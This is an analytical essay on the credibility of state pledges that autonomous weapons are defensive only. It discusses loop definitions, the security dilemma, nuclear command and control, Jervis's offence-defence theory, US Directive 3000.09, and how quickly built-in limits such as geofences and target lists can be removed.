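# Can a military prove that its autonomous weapons are only for defence? The credibility of military AI pledges

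## Autonomous weapons, nuclear command and the promises made about them

Military AI pledges are public promises by states about how they will use artificial intelligence and autonomous machines in war. Some governments say their autonomous weapons are only for defence. Several nuclear powers say people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A pledging state makes each promise, and an observing state, usually an adversary, must decide whether to believe it.

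A state might station two hundred armed autonomous drones along its coast and say that they are there to sink landing craft and will stay in their hangars unless somebody tries to invade. The drones could just as easily cross the strait and attack the neighbour on the other side. That neighbour can buy drones of its own or trust the government's promise.

Japan is building a coastal defence called SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense) out of large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles. According to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2025), their purpose is to defend the country against invasion. Most of the aircraft on the ministry's list are for striking ships at various ranges, one type is for striking vehicles, and another protects radar sites. The ministry's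 *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026) gives a budget of ¥100.1 billion and a target date of fiscal year 2027. According to Zheng's *Why does the PLA object to Japan's drone plans* (2026), the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, wrote in May 2026, "While called a 'shield', it is in reality a 'spear'." The newspaper objected to drones with a range of over 1,000 km, which Japan could combine with long-range missiles.

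### Who picks the target

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The US Department of Defense defines it in nearly the same words in its directive on the subject, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* summarises. Japan's ministry calls its craft "unmanned", but an unmanned drone may still have a pilot on the ground who chooses every target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats target selection as the core of the definition, which excludes programs that only advise an officer on targets and missiles that fly to a target somebody has already chosen.

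Under the UN expert group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the drones would still be autonomous weapons if a commander told them in advance to attack only landing craft, only in a certain stretch of water and only this week. That is because the machine would still find and pick the particular boat. No treaty settles the definition, and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed only to continue drafting until 2028.

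People who work on these weapons describe the operator's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which the weapon finds, selects and attacks a target. With a human in the loop, the coastal drone finds a boat, sends a picture ashore and waits for an officer to approve the attack. With a human on the loop, the drone transmits its choice and attacks unless the officer stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, it attacks without supervision, perhaps because the enemy has jammed the radio link.

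A drone with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, since it can fire without any action by the officer. The US directive contrasts supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones, while a bill in the US Congress counts both as autonomous. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that states have no shared understanding of either "in the loop" or "on the loop". Two governments could therefore sign a pledge with the same wording but take it to cover different weapons.

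The neighbour also cannot assume that the operator's role will stay the same. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Depending on the mission, such a drone may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that the AI carries out. The two hundred coastal drones could have a human in the loop throughout peacetime but not in war, and they would look the same from outside. Giving each operator more craft to handle also pushes towards less human control, because it leaves less time to look at each target. Japan's ministry has asked for ¥2.3 billion to demonstrate the control of several kinds of uncrewed craft at once.

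### The neighbour's reply

The neighbour faces what students of international politics call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Suppose the coastal government is honest but the neighbour cannot tell. If the neighbour trusts it and is wrong, it could lose its fleet or a war, whereas buying drones only costs money. So it buys three hundred and sincerely calls them defensive. The coastal government, knowing that its own intentions were harmless, wonders why a neighbour with nothing to fear is arming. It readily suspects hostile intent and orders more drones. Both governments wanted only safety, but each now faces a larger force than before.

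Arming is still not always the right reply. If the neighbour arms and the promise was honest, it has spent money on a rivalry it did not need, and rivalries sometimes end in war. But if the promise was false and the neighbour believed it, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. The neighbour has to choose before it knows whether the coastal state is honest, because an honest state and a lying one look much alike from across the strait.

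Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who cannot tell how much AI weapons will matter in battle may overestimate their importance to avoid investing too little. Rivals then respond to each other's spending, and some of the damage is done before anyone has deployed a weapon.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear weapons raise the same question of who decides, but with a longer chain of people and machines between the first sensor and the final act. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes the president's authority over nuclear operations from NC3, the means of exercising it, because people often confuse the two. The US Air Force alone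 owns more than a hundred NC3 systems. Other states define the term differently. In China, according to Su and colleagues, it refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems.

In a response to an apparent attack, the chain runs roughly as follows.

1. Warning: satellites and radars pick up what looks like a launch.
2. Assessment: officers, with computers to help them, work out whether the signal is real, what is coming and where it will land.
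3. Decision: the head of state, or whoever holds the authority, chooses whether to use nuclear weapons. In India only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can give approval.
4. Order: the command system carries the decision to the forces, in a form that lets the crews confirm it is genuine.
5. Launch: the crews carry out the order.

Assessment is easy to overlook and can go badly wrong. In 1983 a malfunction in the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system produced a false report of incoming American missiles. The time for assessment can also be very short. After India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. According to Shanahan, a state that means to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land,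 has only minutes for the whole process. In other crises leaders may have days or weeks.

AI can be used at any of these steps. According to Su and colleagues, most of the discussion concerns warning, targeting and support for the people who decide. A president may therefore make the decision in person but still rely on software to interpret the radar data. The extreme case is an automated launch system, the nuclear counterpart of a drone with a human out of the loop. Once switched on, it could launch nuclear weapons without further human action.

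### Three kinds of promise

The coastal government can try to reassure its neighbour with three kinds of promise. "We will only defend" is a promise about intent. "A human will decide" is a promise about how the state will use a weapon it has. "We will not build it" is a promise about capability. Politicians often mix these promises in one speech, but each requires different evidence.

To judge intent, the neighbour would want war plans, standing orders and records of ministers' private conversations. It will rarely get them, and it would have reason to suspect any that the coastal government handed over. Observers therefore rely on what they can see. Global Times' *US-Japan drills lay bare true meaning of Japan's 'exclusive defense' narrative* (2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper, recommends judging a force that claims self-defence by where it puts its missiles and ignoring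 its press releases. The newspaper has a clear motive to portray Japan unfavourably, but most military planners would give the same advice. However, a state that wants to protect an island close to its neighbour has to put weapons close to that neighbour, so their location alone can't show whether its intent is defensive or offensive.

The word "defend" can also cover attacks on another country's territory. The Japanese ministry's budget paper describes counterstrikes on an opponent's territory, to prevent missile attacks, as the minimum necessary self-defence. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the ministry plans to use attack drones together with long-range missiles in such counterstrikes. A government could sincerely promise to "only defend" and still plan to hit its neighbour's bases in a war. The neighbour would need to know what the government counts as defence before any evidence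 of its sincerity was of much use.

A promise about use can be more exact. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 commits the country to a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the principle of human control. To check such a promise, another state would have to learn which software is running, what it can do without a signal from a person, and who approved what and when. Records of exercises and past attacks might help with drones, but nuclear command systems have almost no record of use, and the first clear sign of a broken promise could be a missile in flight. A promise about use also leaves the system's capabilities in place, so its owner could still use them if it changed the rules.

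Capability promises look the easiest to verify, at least when the capability is a physical object. Inspectors can count hulls, and satellites can photograph test ranges. One forbidden drone in a hangar proves a breach, but an empty hangar is weak evidence of compliance if the drones would fit in a shipping container. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they say might have to cover every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional arms. Otherwise, a state could escape the ban by calling its system conventional. They think blanket bans on capabilities are generally unlikely because states want the advantage those capabilities give, and they offer rules on conduct as an alternative.

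If the coastal state promises to have no drones, the neighbour can check by looking for them. Photographs can't confirm a promise to have only non-autonomous drones, because the difference is in the software. To check that promise, the neighbour needs much the same evidence as for a promise about how the drones will be used.

### Evidence, judgement and time

Monitoring is the collection of evidence. Verification includes monitoring and a judgement about whether the evidence is enough to conclude that the pledging state is keeping its promise. The neighbour's satellites may photograph forty launchers on the coast, and its ships may record the drones' radio traffic for a year. Even if this monitoring goes very well, somebody must still judge whether forty launchers are consistent with a force meant only to repel an invasion. Two competent analysts could disagree about the same photographs,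 because the coastal government never said how many launchers that task requires.

Better cameras will not settle that kind of disagreement. The neighbour has to decide how much proof of compliance to require, knowing that a very strict standard will treat honest states as cheats and a lax one will miss real cheats. The judgement is harder when AI processes the evidence. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Emerging Technologies*, a legal study of nuclear disarmament verification, found that existing rules deal mainly with control and due diligence and much less with the reliability of evidence. It argues for standards that would let the parties audit and contest what an AI system concludes from inspection data. Otherwise a state accused of cheating could blame the algorithm, and its accuser might be unable to refute this.

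Even a neighbour that knows a state's intent today may not be able to trust its later conduct. If the neighbour had a source in the coastal cabinet and knew for certain that the government was sincere, it would know only about the current ministers, and the drones may outlast them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called in late 2025 for a fundamental revision of the national defence strategy and then won a landslide in February 2026, according to The Strategist's *Japan is pushing hard on autonomous weapons*. This is not evidence of aggressive aims, but it means a Chinese planner could not treat the old strategy as permanent. Legal limits may not reassure a neighbour either. PLA Daily argued in July 2026 that uncrewed platforms had let Japan get round the constraints in its constitution, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China's military mouthpiece issues full-page warning on Japan's drone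 power*. A costly signal, meaning an act that a state with aggressive aims would lose too much by imitating, can give the neighbour evidence about the present government's aims, but perhaps none about the next government's.

An autonomous weapon can also act in ways its owner did not intend while the same government is in office. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an autonomous system on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The government that deployed it did not want a fight, but the neighbour, with a damaged patrol boat and perhaps some dead sailors, could not readily tell the machine's mistake from an order.

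## Whether a defensive weapon can be told from an offensive one

The neighbour would have less to fear if it could see from the coastal drones themselves that they were no use for an invasion. Political scientists use the term offence-defence distinguishability for how easily an observer can tell weapons that only protect from weapons that can also attack. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, distinguishability and whether offence or defence has the advantage.

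Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis proposed judging this by how many dollars a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and by whether a state does better to strike first or to wait with the forces it already has. He combined this variable with a second, whether defensive weapons can be told from offensive ones, to describe four situations.

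| | Weapons look alike | Weapons look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence has the advantage** | Doubly dangerous | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible |
| **Defence has the advantage** | Security dilemma, but both states can be safe at once | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous case, where attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, a coastal government that only wants to defend itself can do almost nothing to show it. Its best protection is the ability to hit the neighbour's ports first, so it buys what an aggressor would buy, and in a crisis both governments have a reason to shoot early. If the weapons look alike but defence has the advantage, the government still can't show its aims, but the neighbour can tolerate the uncertainty. A dollar of coastal defence offsets several dollars of invasion fleet, so both sides can afford to protect themselves.

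Honest governments do better when defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. If offence has the advantage, the coastal government can refuse to buy offensive weapons, which gives its neighbour some evidence of its intentions. However, protecting the coast by defence alone will be expensive, and the government may not be able to afford it. If defence has the advantage, an honest government buys the cheap defensive weapons it wanted anyway, and a government that buys offensive weapons gives its neighbours early warning that it may attack.

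Jervis did not expect weapons to divide perfectly into offensive and defensive. A state with no aggressive aims may want offensive weapons to help a distant ally or retake lost land, and an aggressor needs defensive ones to hold what it takes. He quoted Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, who said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis's rough test was that a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land.

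### Six weapons and four tests

Militaries already have some autonomous or nearly autonomous weapons that they describe as defensive. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US and allied navies mount on ships to shoot down missiles in the last mile or so of their flight. Israel's Iron Dome uses radar to predict where incoming rockets will land, then fires small missiles at those that would hit something worth protecting. South Korea has tried out sentry guns, such as the SGR-A1, on its border with the North. Naval mines are much older, and Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, counts them as extremely simple autonomous weapons.

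The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals. The newest of the six are interceptor drones, small, cheap aircraft that chase other drones and blow them up. Ukraine began using interceptors in large numbers in 2025, and Poland and Romania began deploying an American type, Merops, late that year. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows why these countries want them: in October 2025 alone, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles.

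Some of these weapons usually have a person in the loop. Officers normally approve Iron Dome's launches, and pilots control many interceptor drones until the last seconds of flight.

| Weapon | Reach | Main targets | What triggers an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | About a mile, from a ship that can sail anywhere | Missiles, aircraft, small boats | An object approaching on a threatening path |
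| Iron Dome | Up to about 70 km, from launchers that trucks can move | Rockets, shells, drones | A rocket heading for a protected area |
| Sentry gun | A few kilometres, from a fixed post | People | A person entering a forbidden zone |
| Naval mine | Close to where it lies | Ships, submarines | A passing hull |
| Harpy | Hundreds of kilometres | Radars | A radar that somebody has switched on |
| Interceptor drone | Tens of kilometres | Drones | A drone in the air |

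**Stated purpose.** The coastal government could call a weapon defensive because of its purpose, but even an honest statement of purpose may not show that the weapon is only for defence. A Phalanx is meant to protect the ship it sits on, even when that ship is carrying marines to invade another country. Kallenborn observes that most autonomous weapons so far have served tactical defence, but that tactical defence can support an offensive strategy by protecting an invading force from the defenders' fire. Militaries also don't always organise their weapons by purpose. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put offensive and defensive unmanned systems under a single manager.

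**Range and mobility.** This test is the closest to Jervis's own, and it works well for a sentry gun bolted to a concrete post but badly for mines. A mine can't go anywhere by itself, but in May 1972 American aircraft dropped mines into the approaches to Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. Phalanx has a range of a mile, but the ships that carry it can cross an ocean. If the coastal drones can fly far enough to hit an invasion fleet as it leaves port, they can also hit the port. A government could shorten their range, but then it would have to let the fleet come closer before the drones could attack. It also has a good military reason to keep its launchers mobile, since an enemy can find a fixed one before the war and destroy it in the first hour.

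**Type of target.** A weapon that can hit only missiles or drones can't take territory, so by this test Iron Dome looks the most defensive of the weapons in the table. But a weapon may later be able to hit more kinds of target. Later versions of Phalanx let the crew fire at small boats and helicopters, and in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx locked onto and shot down a US Navy attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. (Both crew members survived.) An interceptor drone is a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge, so with different recognition software it could dive on a parked aeroplane. A weapon that attacks only equipment can also be offensive. Harpy attacks radars, and states often begin an air campaign by destroying the other side's air-defence radars. The sentry gun looks very offensive by this test because it shoots people, although it would be the least useful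 of the six in an invasion.

A state might promise that its weapons will fire only in response to an attack. Phalanx and Iron Dome mostly fit this promise, because they need a target in the air before they fire. But a mine explodes under a ship that is only passing, and Harpy attacks a radar whose crew may have switched it on out of fear. The promise can also be bad for an honest defender. Drones meant to sink landing craft have to do so before the soldiers get ashore, and if the invader held its fire until then, as it might, the promise would stop the drones from attacking in time.

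The tests work better in combination. A fixed, short-range gun that shoots only at incoming shells gives a neighbour little reason to expect an invasion. But it would not stop an invasion fleet, so a state that fears invasion will also want other weapons, which its neighbour will worry about.

### Why a shield can threaten

A weapon that can only stop missiles may still make an attack easier, because it weakens the retaliation that helps deter a state from attacking. If the coastal state protects its air bases with interceptor drones, the neighbour cannot hit back at those bases as hard, and the coastal state can attack at less risk. The problem is most serious with nuclear weapons, where the threat of retaliation is nearly all the protection a state has. Jervis thought that nuclear deterrence works like an advantage for the defence, because although no state can stop a nuclear attack, launching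 one is pointless if the attacker will be destroyed too.

A missile shield could disturb this, as an example with some invented numbers shows. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and its rival has 44 interceptors, the number the US had in place in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. The rival fires two interceptors at each warhead, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of a hit, so a warhead that faces two gets through a quarter of the time. If all 300 warheads come at once, the rival can engage only 22 and will stop 16 or 17, about 5% of the attack. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 280 warheads on the ground, only 20 are left to fire back. The rival can then engage all of them, and it stops about 15, or 75%.

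The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a version of this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Each agreed not to defend its whole territory and to keep no more than 100 interceptors at each of two sites, which they cut to one site in 1974. The treaty also covered air-defence missiles, which might be able to stop a ballistic missile if improved. It banned giving them that capability or testing them against ballistic missiles in flight, regardless of their purpose. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards.

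The radar rule was useful because observers could check it by satellite. In 1983 the US spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, but observers could see that it was in the wrong place without settling what it was for. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed protection from states such as North Korea and Iran. Russia and China objected that a system built against a small arsenal could grow, and China had more reason to worry because its own arsenal was small. For years American officials replied that a few dozen interceptors could not stop Russia's missiles, and that the US relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. They also pointed out that Russia has long kept nuclear-armed interceptors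 around Moscow.

That reply became harder to make in January 2025, when President Trump announced the programme now called Golden Dome. His order named attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" and called for interceptors in space. In a joint statement that May, Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilising and complained that the US was ignoring the link between offensive and defensive nuclear arms. The administration argues that a government has a duty to protect its citizens from any missile, and that the shield would also help keep American forces able to retaliate.

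I think neither side's position can be dismissed on the numbers alone.

In the invented example, five warheads still get through, and hardly any president would trade five cities for a successful first strike. But building missiles takes years, so a Chinese planner has to prepare now for a much larger shield that China might face later. The planner will also consider other American policies. Perry World House (2026) reports that the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, wants limited nuclear options that could help the US manage escalation in a conventional war, and a shield makes such options look more usable. The obvious response to a shield is to build more warheads, and no agreement has capped them since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

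### How the Pentagon draws the line

The US military treats some autonomous weapons more leniently because they are defensive, so it has had to write down which ones count. Its rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Supervised weapons for local defence are exempt from this senior review, though they still go through ordinary testing, legal review and procurement.

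To qualify, a weapon must have a human on the loop. It must attack only "materiel", a military term for equipment, which covers ships and aircraft as well as missiles. It must also be used to intercept urgent or massed attacks on a base, ship, aircraft or vehicle with people in it. The exemption therefore combines all four tests of purpose, reach, target and who fires first. Phalanx fits it closely. A sentry gun that chose human targets by itself would need senior review even though it can't move. Drones meant to sink landing craft across a strait probably would too.

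A foreign observer would find some large gaps in the directive. "Local" means close to whatever the weapon is protecting, which can be a warship off another country's coast. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even when no attack is under way. The directive doesn't cover mines. The exemptions also depend on how the military intends to use the weapon, which officials record in internal documents. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about which weapons go through the review.

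The Pentagon wrote the directive to prevent accidents and keep commanders in control, not to reassure China. Commanders need fresh approval to use an exempt weapon outside its defensive role, and a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets also requires a new review. But the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in an urgent case. The Pentagon also wants proof that crews can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour. A neighbouring country might reasonably notice that the same ability makes it quicker to give the weapon a new kind of target.

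The rules are changing too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. That deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 exemptions may no longer be in force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would legally require the review process and make weapons record how they chose their targets. The Pentagon also wants defensive weapons sooner. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November memo meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons.

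### Does autonomy favour the defender?

If defence had a large advantage, the neighbour could worry less about telling the weapons apart. Kallenborn gives several reasons why autonomy might help defenders. Defensive weapons often don't need to move and can be designed for ground their owner knows, so they should be cheaper and a state can buy more of them. Machine vision also depends heavily on its training data, and an attacker has to take its machines into places where fog, snow, unfamiliar buildings or deliberate tricks may confuse them. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving.

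There are also good arguments that autonomous weapons favour offence. Swarms of cheap drones can overwhelm air defences and clear the way for crewed aircraft. A government that risks machines instead of soldiers may find it easier to start a war. Kallenborn also considers whether networks of underwater sensors and uncrewed craft could one day find every nuclear submarine. That would help an attacker even if the network never fired a shot, because it would threaten the victim's ability to retaliate. But processing so much data and then hitting all the submarines would be very hard.

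The air war over Ukraine shows how quickly the balance between offence and defence can shift. A Shahed is estimated to cost between about $20,000 and $50,000. A defender who shoots one down with a Patriot missile, at roughly $4 million, spends around a hundred dollars for each dollar the attacker spends, which by Jervis's measure gives offence an enormous advantage. With an interceptor drone at around $2,500, the defender spends less than ten cents per dollar at the middle of that range, and even three interceptors would cost less than one Shahed. These figures leave out the radars and crews, and the damage from drones that get through. But an invading army could use the same cheap interceptors to protect its supply columns. The evidence so far supports Kallenborn's view that the balance depends on which uses of autonomy turn out to matter most, so a neighbour cannot count on being in one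 of Jervis's safer situations.

### Rules about behaviour

Because a weapon's purpose is hard to tell from the weapon itself, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that oversight should depend on its technical behaviour rather than its makers' intentions. They would give extra scrutiny to a weapon that meets two conditions. First, it depends on machine learning in a way that brings particular risks, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, whether or not a person supervises. One of their examples is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

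Testers can check compliance with a rule of this kind by trying a weapon in a desert, whereas nobody can test an intention. The rule would also survive a change of government, since the machine behaves the same way whoever is in office. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat Harpy, the most clearly offensive of the six weapons, as an older, predictable weapon that existing rules already cover. An interceptor drone that recognises its targets with a neural network would need the extra scrutiny. That makes sense if the danger is an accident, but it does little to reassure a neighbour who fears a deliberate attack by weapons that work as designed.

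The system to examine may be software rather than a drone. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, and expects such software to make decisions in both offence and defence. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours the smaller change of tightening terms that people routinely confuse, such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

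Behaviour that an outsider can watch is more promising. The ABM Treaty's negotiators got furthest when they wrote rules about where a radar stood and what a missile did in a test. The coastal government could similarly promise never to exercise its drones beyond a set distance from shore, and the neighbour could check with its ships and radars. The drones could still fly farther in a war, but their crews would not have practised it, and any practice would give the neighbour some warning.

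## Limits built into the weapon, and how quickly they can be removed

The coastal government could go further than a promise about exercises and build the drones to turn back 60 km from shore, whatever their crews intend. A built-in limit is a restriction in a weapon's hardware or software on where, when or against what it will work. Unlike a promise, it can't be lifted by a new prime minister just changing the policy, because somebody also has to alter the drones. The neighbouring government will want to know how long that would take and whether its own monitoring would reveal the change.

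### Limits in software

A geofence is a boundary in software. The drone works out its position by satellite navigation, compares it with a stored map and stops at the edge of a forbidden zone. The Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced geofences in 2013 to keep drones away from places such as airports and prisons. Fortune (2015) described a later version that kept drones out of restricted airspace, although customers with verified accounts could unlock some zones themselves. In January 2025 the company replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings. Owners made the change by connecting the flight app to the internet and clicking "Update" (DJI, 2025), which did not alter the drone's appearance.

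An army could protect its geofence much better against its own soldiers, but the government would still control the software. The designers also have to decide what the drone does when it loses the satellite signal, as it often will in a war. If it locks, the neighbour can disarm the coastal defence by jamming the signal, but if it keeps operating, the coastal state's own technicians can get around the geofence by unplugging an antenna.

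A military can also limit a weapon to a list of permitted targets. Weapons already in service choose their own targets within parameters that designers or operators set beforehand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) gives the example of LRASM, an American anti-ship missile that can pick out a particular vessel in a group. The list may be a file that the crew loads before launch and can replace in minutes, or part of a trained image-recognition model. Training a model to recognise parked aircraft could take months, but engineers can do that in an office years ahead and store the model until it is needed.

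Adding such a list can take longer than deleting it. In 2023 the German defence ministry reportedly asked the maker of the Taurus cruise missile to program in target limits so that Ukraine could not fire it at Russia (DW, *Germany in talks to send Taurus missiles to Ukraine*, 2023). Industry sources said the work was possible but would take several weeks (Espreso, *Scholz will provide Ukraine with Taurus missiles*). Germany has repeatedly refused to send the missiles, even though it could have had the limits designed to its own wishes. RBC-Ukraine's *Germany will develop upgraded Taurus missiles* attributes the refusal to fear of strikes on Russian territory.

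A time window needs only a clock and two dates in the weapon's settings, and an operator can change the dates. Some landmines have a time limit that is harder to remove because it depends on a battery, which runs down after a set period and leaves the mine unable to explode as designed.

Activation codes keep a weapon locked until somebody enters the right number. The best-known example is permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the US might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, point out that these locks constrain individuals, not the military as a whole. Codes could reassure a neighbouring country about a rogue officer, but the government that pledged to use the weapon only for defence can issue them whenever it likes.

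A software limit is harder to evade when somebody else controls it. In February 2026 SpaceX agreed with Ukraine to stop Russian troops from using its Starlink satellite internet. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes how the company began switching off every unregistered terminal in Ukraine, and any terminal moving faster than 90 km/h, to keep them off attack drones. SpaceX applies these rules over its network, so a Russian soldier can't remove them by opening the terminal. Russian forces looked for ways around them, such as recruiting Ukrainians to register terminals. But the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) found that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines.

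The coastal government could copy this by running its drones through a foreign network. But a foreign company could then switch off the country's defences during an invasion, and few governments would accept that.

### Limits in hardware

Some physical limits are sturdier. A gun on a concrete mount can't follow an invasion fleet. A drone powered through a cable from the ground can't fly beyond the cable's reach, and a drone with a small fuel tank can't cross a wide strait.

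A drone's range can also be limited by its radio link, which the pilot can lose long before the fuel or battery runs out. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers extended the reach of small drones that pilots fly by video when they began fitting Starlink terminals to drones in large numbers in early 2026. Software that let such a drone find its own targets could have much the same effect, because the drone could continue its attack after losing the link. A government that calls its drones short-range because of their radios is therefore describing a limit that software could remove.

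An interceptor that can't strike the ground would be very reassuring, but its designers would have to build in that limit. Since 2022 Russia has fired S-300 missiles, designed to shoot down aircraft, at ground targets in Ukraine. An interceptor that carries no explosive and destroys drones by ramming them would do little damage to a bunker, though it could still wreck a radar dish.

How well a built-in limit holds depends heavily on who can replace the missing part, as American weapons sent to Ukraine show. The US sent M777 howitzers without satellite navigation or the associated computers, and Ukraine's army soon installed its own systems, according to DW's *Why is the US sending 'downgraded' weaponry to Ukraine?* (2023). The US also altered its HIMARS rocket launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS missiles, which reach up to 300 km. Officials said the changes were to both hardware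 and software (LB.ua, 2022). An analyst told DW that the US could reverse them if it chose.

Russia would have found those changes hard to check. The Pentagon refused to discuss them. *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* (Trevithick, 2022) noted that the containers for the long-range missiles are meant to look the same from outside as those for the shorter-range rockets.

The removal times in this table are rough illustrations, since they depend on the design.

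| Limit | Can an outsider see it? | Time to remove | Cost to the defender in battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | No | Minutes | Drones can't chase a retreating enemy; jamming may lock them |
| Target list | No | Minutes, with a new list ready | The enemy can use vessels that aren't on it |
| Time window | No | Minutes | No defence outside the window |
| Activation code | No | Seconds to minutes | Low, unless the code fails to arrive |
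| Fixed mount | Yes, by satellite | Weeks | The enemy can find it and strike it first |
| Small fuel tank | Partly, from size and test flights | Days to months | Less time to attack an approaching fleet |
| Power cable | Yes, at close range | Days | Very short reach |
| Interceptor with no explosive | Rarely | Weeks to months | No use against ships |

### The timing test

A limit does not have to be permanent to be useful. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, said that verification works if a state can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the cheat any benefit. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, applies that standard to treaties on military AI. For a built-in limit it becomes a simple inequality, with detection timed from the moment the work of removal begins:

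time to remove > time to detect + time to respond

Suppose the strait is 150 km wide and the coastal state's 200 drones have a geofence at 60 km. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A technician takes 20 minutes to send every drone a new map. The neighbour's satellites can't detect the update, so the first sign is a drone crossing the line. At 180 km/h, the drones then need 30 minutes to reach the far coast, but the neighbour needs ten days to disperse its ships and ready its air defences.

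A faster response would not make this limit effective, because the neighbour detects the removal only after it is complete. Even if the response took no time, the left side of the inequality would be smaller than the right.

Now suppose the coastal state's missile battery is on concrete mounts, out of range of the neighbour's port. To threaten the port, the state must move the battery to an outlying island, which takes 21 days. A satellite passes every couple of days, and the neighbour's analysts are sure by day 5 that the battery is being moved. The neighbour then needs ten days to respond. The limit passes the test because the neighbour is ready on day 15, six days before the battery can fire.

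Small changes could reverse that result. A week of cloud would delay detection to day 12, and the neighbour would be ready on day 22, one day late. If the coastal state has already poured concrete on the island, perhaps on the pretext of building a lighthouse, the move might take only four days. The neighbour could respond faster by keeping its forces permanently dispersed and ready, but to the coastal state that would look like preparation for war.

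One altered drone is little threat, so the time needed to alter many of them also matters. If each drone has a welded plate that takes a crew six hours to remove, 200 drones would take 1,200 crew-hours. Ten crews working ten hours a day would finish in 12 days, and forty crews in three. If the limit is in software instead, an update could remove it from 200 drones in about the same time as from one.

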